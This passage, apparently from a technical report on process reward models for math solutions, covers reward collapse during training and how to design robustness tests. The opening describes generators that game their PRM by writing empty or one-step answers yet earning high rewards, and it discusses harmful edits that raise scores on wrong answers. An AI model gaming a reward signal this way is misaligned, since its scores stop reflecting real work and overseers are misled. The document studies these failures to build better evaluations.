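| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed in under 50 iterations | No collapse in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred | No collapse in 532 iterations |
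| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed at about 30 | Collapsed at about 100 |

With the human-labelled PRM, the generators ended up writing almost nothing and still earned a reward of about 0.65. With the other PRM, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after one correct opening step and earned rewards of up to 0.99. Results were good where training didn't collapse, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B reaching 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% after training on verified answers.

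Noisy labels can't fully explain this kind of failure, because the PRM trained on expert labels failed sooner. To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning, using labels produced by the PRM that had learned without labels. The empty responses disappeared, but the generator now wrote its whole solution as one long step. Since the human-labelled PRM was trained by the same method, the kind of failure seems to come from the pattern of the labels.

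Adding verified answers to the reward doesn't reliably help. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by using verified answers for 10% of the problems. When Gadetsky and colleagues did the same, one generator collapsed earlier than it had with the human-labelled PRM alone.

### What test coverage can certify

A developer who has tested many kinds of edit may want to claim that the PRM is safe against most of them. Shihab and Afrin work out what such a claim can mean. They sort edits into cells, for example five kinds of edit at five sizes, which makes 25. The severity of a cell is the largest score gain that any edit in it can achieve while making a right answer wrong. Suppose a share ρ of the cells has a severity of at most ε, and no other cell exceeds U. Then

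$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)U,$$

and the share of cells worse than ε is at most 1 − ρ. If 24 of 25 cells have a severity of at most 0.02 and nothing is known about the last one, so that U = 1, the average is at most 0.06 and at most 4% of cells are bad. The worst case can still be 1.

No formula based on coverage alone can do better. If all 25 cells are equally bad, fixing 24 of them leaves the worst case unchanged. In a simulation with 576 cells, Shihab and Afrin found that after 96% were fixed, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

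A search usually isn't enough to bound even the average. If 45 attempts find no harmful edit in a cell, the 46th might, so an unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper limit on severity. Retraining the PRM to fix some cells can also make others worse, and U has to allow for that.

A worst-case guarantee would also require every possible harmful edit to lie within some distance r of a tested one, and the score gain to change by at most L per unit of distance. The worst-case gain would then be at most ε + Lr. Nobody has established r or L for ordinary written solutions, and 25 cells are far from covering everything a generator could write.

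The difference between the average and the worst case also appeared when Shihab and Afrin retrained Qwen's PRM on the harmful edits they had found. On 54 new problems, the number with a successful edit fell from eight to between two and four, depending on the training run. The largest gain fell proportionally less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The drop in frequency matters most to a user scoring ordinary solutions. But a generator trained on the PRM's scores can learn to produce the remaining cases, so a low average offers little protection during such training.

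## How should a robustness test be set up?

Suppose a team has a large set of weakly labelled solutions and wants to know whether a filter that discards more than half of them would make a PRM more reliable on harder problems. Published results rarely answer this question because several things change at once. Filtered training sets are smaller than unfiltered ones, and the solutions in harder test sets are usually longer and come from different generators.

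Most of the statistics a small team needs, the use of equal training-set sizes and the checks for overlap all come from published work on evaluating language models. The random subset, the side-by-side thresholds and the separate scoring of solutions the filter would discard are proposals rather than established practice.

### Four training sets

The team trains four PRMs from the same base model. The sizes below apply if the team starts with the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K, ignores the human labels at first, and makes its own weak labels for the same solutions.

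| Training set | Solutions | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | All 75,000 | Weak |
| Filtered | The 30,000 that pass the filter | Weak |
| Random | 30,000 drawn at random | Weak |
| Reference | The same 30,000 random solutions | Human |

- Comparing filtered with random shows what the filter's choice of solutions adds, since both sets are the same size.
- Comparing raw with random shows what more data of the same quality adds.
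- Comparing reference with random shows how much the label errors cost, since the solutions are identical.

Chan and colleagues report no random set of this kind, so the value of their selection rule remains unclear.

Hase and colleagues set a precedent for training sets of equal size by using 160 examples whether the data were easy or hard. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds that selected different examples. Three to five runs per training set, each on a new random subset, would serve the same purpose here.

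Training sets of equal size also keep the length of training equal. Chan and colleagues trained for three passes over the data in batches of 256. If a batch means 256 solutions, their full set gave about 4,100 updates and each selected set about 1,200. Comparing the full raw set with the random subset therefore includes the effect of longer training, unless the team fixes the number of updates.

A consensus filter removes some bad labels but also shifts the data towards short, easy solutions. A second random subset with the same mix of difficulty and length as the filtered set would separate these effects. If the filter uses a judge, a random subset with the judge's labels would show whether requiring agreement adds anything to using the judge alone. Both subsets are worth adding if the team has the resources for more training runs.

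### One change at a time

Each test set should differ from the baseline in one respect.

| Test set | Problems | Generator | Length of solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Familiar subject and level | A | Usual |
| Difficulty | Same subject, harder | A | Matched to baseline |
| Subject | New subject, similar difficulty | A | Matched to baseline |
| Length | Same as baseline | A | Longer |
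| Generator | Same as baseline | B | Matched to baseline |

Generator A doesn't have to be the model that wrote the training solutions, as long as it writes both the baseline and the shifted solutions.

A robustness test needs more than one measure of difficulty. Hase and colleagues used seven, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and found that they correlated only weakly with one another. A team could use both the competition level of a problem and the share of attempts that generator A gets right.

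Matching by length leaves out the longest solutions to hard problems, which users will still want to check, so the team should also report the result without matching. It would also be useful to test on harder problems solved by generator B. A PRM might perform well when either the difficulty or the generator changes but not when both do, and both may change together in use.

Labelling 800 solutions would take about 2,000 hours if each needed the 90 minutes of labelling and 63 minutes of review that Pandit and colleagues needed. Shorter problems take less time, but a small team should still begin with existing labels. ProcessBench records which model wrote each solution, so the team can compare the benchmark's easy and hard parts using only generators that appear in both. It can then pay for new labels on the one shift that matters most to its users.

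When the team removes test problems that overlap with the training pool, it should also remove reworded near copies. Any overlap it misses would favour the raw PRM, which was trained on 2.5 times as many solutions.

The base model's earlier training is harder to check. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that their models had memorised test questions, and they recommend test sets that are private or newer than the model's training data. Memorised answers should affect comparisons between the four PRMs less, because all four share a base model. But if the baseline problems are old and public and the harder ones are new, memorisation could exaggerate the drop in performance.

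### Thresholds fixed in advance

The team should choose each PRM's threshold on familiar solutions that are in neither the training set nor the test sets. It then reports two F1 scores on the new problems, one with this threshold and one with whichever threshold turns out best in hindsight. These divide the drop into two parts:

$$F_{\text{familiar}} - F_{\text{fixed}} = \left(F_{\text{familiar}} - F_{\text{best}}\right) + \left(F_{\text{best}} - F_{\text{fixed}}\right).$$

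The first bracket is roughly the loss from ranking steps less accurately, which a new threshold can't fix. The second is the loss from a shift in the level of the scores.

Pandit and colleagues tried 17 thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on half of their benchmark and found that PRM performance varied considerably. Reporting the best score from many thresholds slightly overstates performance, because the winning threshold may owe part of its score to luck on those particular problems. Choosing the threshold on one half of the problems, scoring the other half, and then swapping the halves removes most of this bias.

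### Solutions the filter would discard

A filtered PRM has trained only on solutions that passed the filter, but users will also give it solutions the filter would have discarded. To compare its performance on the two kinds, the team weakly labels the test solutions by the same method as the training solutions, then uses the same filter to sort them into those it would keep and those it would discard. The team still uses the reference labels to judge whether the PRM is right.

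In Chan and colleagues' comparison of training groups, the PRM trained only on agreed steps with disputed neighbours lost 5.1 points of F1 between the familiar cell lines and the new one. The PRM trained only on disputed steps with agreed neighbours lost 1.9 points, though it still scored lower than the first PRM on the new cell line. So agreement on the training labels doesn't guarantee a small drop, at least when the PRM is choosing final answers.

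### Confidence intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population. For an accuracy p measured on n independent items, the standard error and the 95% interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

With 500 flawed solutions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is 4.4 percentage points either way. Hard2Verify appears to have scored Qwen's PRMs on 18 flawless solutions, which at the same accuracy gives an interval of about 23 points either way.

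The formula is too optimistic when the test has several solutions to each problem, because a PRM that misunderstands the problem may misjudge all of them. If each problem has m solutions and the results within a problem have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With four solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.38, which raises the 4.4 points to 6.0. On real benchmarks with related questions, Miller found factors from 1.1 to just over 3.

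For F1, which combines two accuracies, it is easier to estimate the interval by resampling:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, and include all the solutions to each problem drawn.
2. Calculate both PRMs' F1 scores on this sample and the difference between them.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

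*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because its paraphrases of the same question aren't independent. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has functions for resampling by group.

Resampling problems doesn't capture the differences between training runs, so the team should also report the result for each run. The team can check its intervals by comparing two runs of the same method on random subsets, as if they were different methods. If these comparisons regularly find a "significant" difference, the intervals are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a similar check on two samples from the same model, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small.

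### Comparing PRMs on the same items

Step 2 uses the same sample for both PRMs because some solutions are hard for any PRM, and comparing on the same items cancels much of that variation. Miller gives the standard error of a difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{corr}(A,B)}.$$

Suppose one PRM locates 250 of 500 errors and another locates 225 of the same 500, a difference of 5 percentage points. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 ± 6.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the two PRMs' results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis narrows the interval to 5 ± 4.4 points, which excludes zero.

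A paired comparison requires every PRM to score every item, but published results don't always meet this requirement. On Hard2Verify, the reported accuracies are consistent with a test of 100 solutions for Qwen's PRMs, only 90 for Skywork's PRMs, and all 200 for the prompted judges.

The same formula can be used before a test to estimate how small a difference it can detect. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors. In the example above, that is 6 points, or nearly 9 if related solutions multiply the standard error by 1.38. Detecting a 3-point difference would require more than four times as many problems.

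Four PRMs allow six pairwise comparisons, and one may look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. At least one of the six comparisons gave a false positive in 19% of the simulations. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 6 for each comparison reduced this to 4%. The simplest approach is to name one main comparison before the test, such as filtered against random on harder problems, and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

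Showing that a PRM is robust requires a different test, because a small test can fail to find a significant drop even when there is one. The team should set the largest acceptable drop in advance, say 5 points, and call the PRM robust only if the whole interval for the drop lies below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* also sets such limits in advance. If the baseline and the shifted set use different problems, pairing can't narrow this interval, so showing robustness takes more data than comparing PRMs.

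### When the reference labels are wrong

Experts also make mistakes. If a PRM judges a share a of items correctly and a share ε of the reference labels are wrong, independently of the PRM's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon.$$

A PRM with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86% when 5% of the test labels are wrong (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Even a perfect PRM would score only 95%. A 5% label error rate also shrinks the differences between PRMs' scores by a tenth.

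The greater danger is that experts make more mistakes when they label harder problems. If label errors rise from 2% on an easier set to 15% on a harder one, a PRM that is right 90% of the time on both will have its measured accuracy fall from 88% to 78%, which would look like a loss of robustness.

Reversing the formula probably won't recover the true accuracy, because it assumes that the PRM's mistakes are independent of the experts', and a subtle error can fool both. With a true accuracy of 90% and 5% of labels wrong, the measured accuracy can range from 85% (if the PRM and the experts never make the same mistake) to 95% (if the PRM makes every mistake the experts made).

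Label errors also distort results more in the smaller group. Suppose a test has 750 flawed solutions and 250 flawless ones, and experts mislabel 5% of each. The group labeled flawless then has 275 solutions, of which about 14% are actually flawed, and a PRM that correctly rejects those is marked wrong.

A second expert should relabel a random sample from every test set without seeing the first labels. Agreement between the two sets of labels should be reported separately for each test set, because the concern is whether it falls as the problems change.

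### An invented test, from results to decision

A team trains the four PRMs to find the first error in solutions to olympiad problems. Before testing, the team decides that it will adopt the filter if the filtered PRM beats the random one on hard problems and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. It also decides to let a PRM work without human review only if the PRM locates at least half of the errors and accepts at least 80% of flawless solutions.

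The familiar and hard test sets each have 200 problems with four solutions by the same generator, giving 500 flawed and 300 flawless solutions. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Training set | Familiar, F1 | Hard, errors located | Hard, flawless accepted | Hard, F1 | Hard, F1 with best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 72.0 | 36% | 71% | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| Random | 70.5 | 34% | 70% | 45.8 | 49.5 |
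| Filtered | 78.2 | 42% | 72% | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| Reference | 81.5 | 54% | 84% | 65.7 | 67.0 |

On hard problems, the filtered PRM beats the random one by 7.3 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 13.0. The gap is 5.9, 7.1 and 8.9 points in the three pairs of runs, so it doesn't depend on a single run. The raw PRM beats the random one by only 2.0 points despite having 2.5 times as much data. The filter's choice of solutions therefore helps, and the team adopts the filter.

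Filtering hasn't made the PRM more robust, because the filtered and random PRMs both lose about 25 points between familiar and hard problems. A better threshold would recover about 6 of the filtered PRM's 25 points, and the rest is mainly due to poorer ranking. The reference PRM loses 16 points, so better labels would probably reduce the drop without removing it.

The team then applies the filter to the 500 flawed solutions to hard problems:

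| Training set | Errors located, filter would keep (200) | Errors located, filter would discard (300) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 42% | 32% |
| Random | 40% | 30% |
| Filtered | 60% | 30% |
| Reference | 66% | 46% |

The filtered PRM locates errors better than the random PRM only on solutions that its filter would have kept. On the others it does no better, although a test with 300 related solutions could miss a difference of several points.

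The filtered PRM fails both requirements for working without review. The reference PRM meets them on average, but its intervals extend down to 48% of errors located and 79% of flawless solutions accepted, so it may not meet them on new problems. The team uses the filtered PRM to suggest where a human reviewer should look first. The team spends its remaining budget on expert labels for hard solutions that the filter discards, because more weak labels of the same kind seem to add little.

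### What to report

A reader needs the following to check such a result:

- **Training data:** the number of solutions and steps, how the team made the labels, what share the filter kept at each level of difficulty, and the number of updates and training runs.
- **Meaning of the score:** whether it estimates correctness or success, how training treated steps after the first error, and the aggregation rule if the test ranks whole solutions.
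- **Test sets:** the number of problems, flawed solutions and flawless solutions, the generator, the average length, and every known difference from the baseline.
- **Reference labels:** who made them, what counted as an error, and the agreement rate for each test set.
- **Thresholds:** where the team chose them, and the results with both the fixed threshold and the best one in hindsight.
- **Results:** accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions as well as F1, for familiar and new problems, with separate figures for solutions the filter would keep and discard.
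- **Uncertainty:** intervals that allow for related solutions, paired differences between PRMs, the result of each training run, and the number of comparisons made.
- **Missing items:** how many solutions each PRM failed to score, and whether the comparison leaves them out for every PRM.
- **Overlap:** how the team searched for shared problems, how many it removed, and whether the test problems are newer than the base model's training data.
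- **Decisions made in advance:** the main comparison, the largest acceptable drop and the requirements for use.
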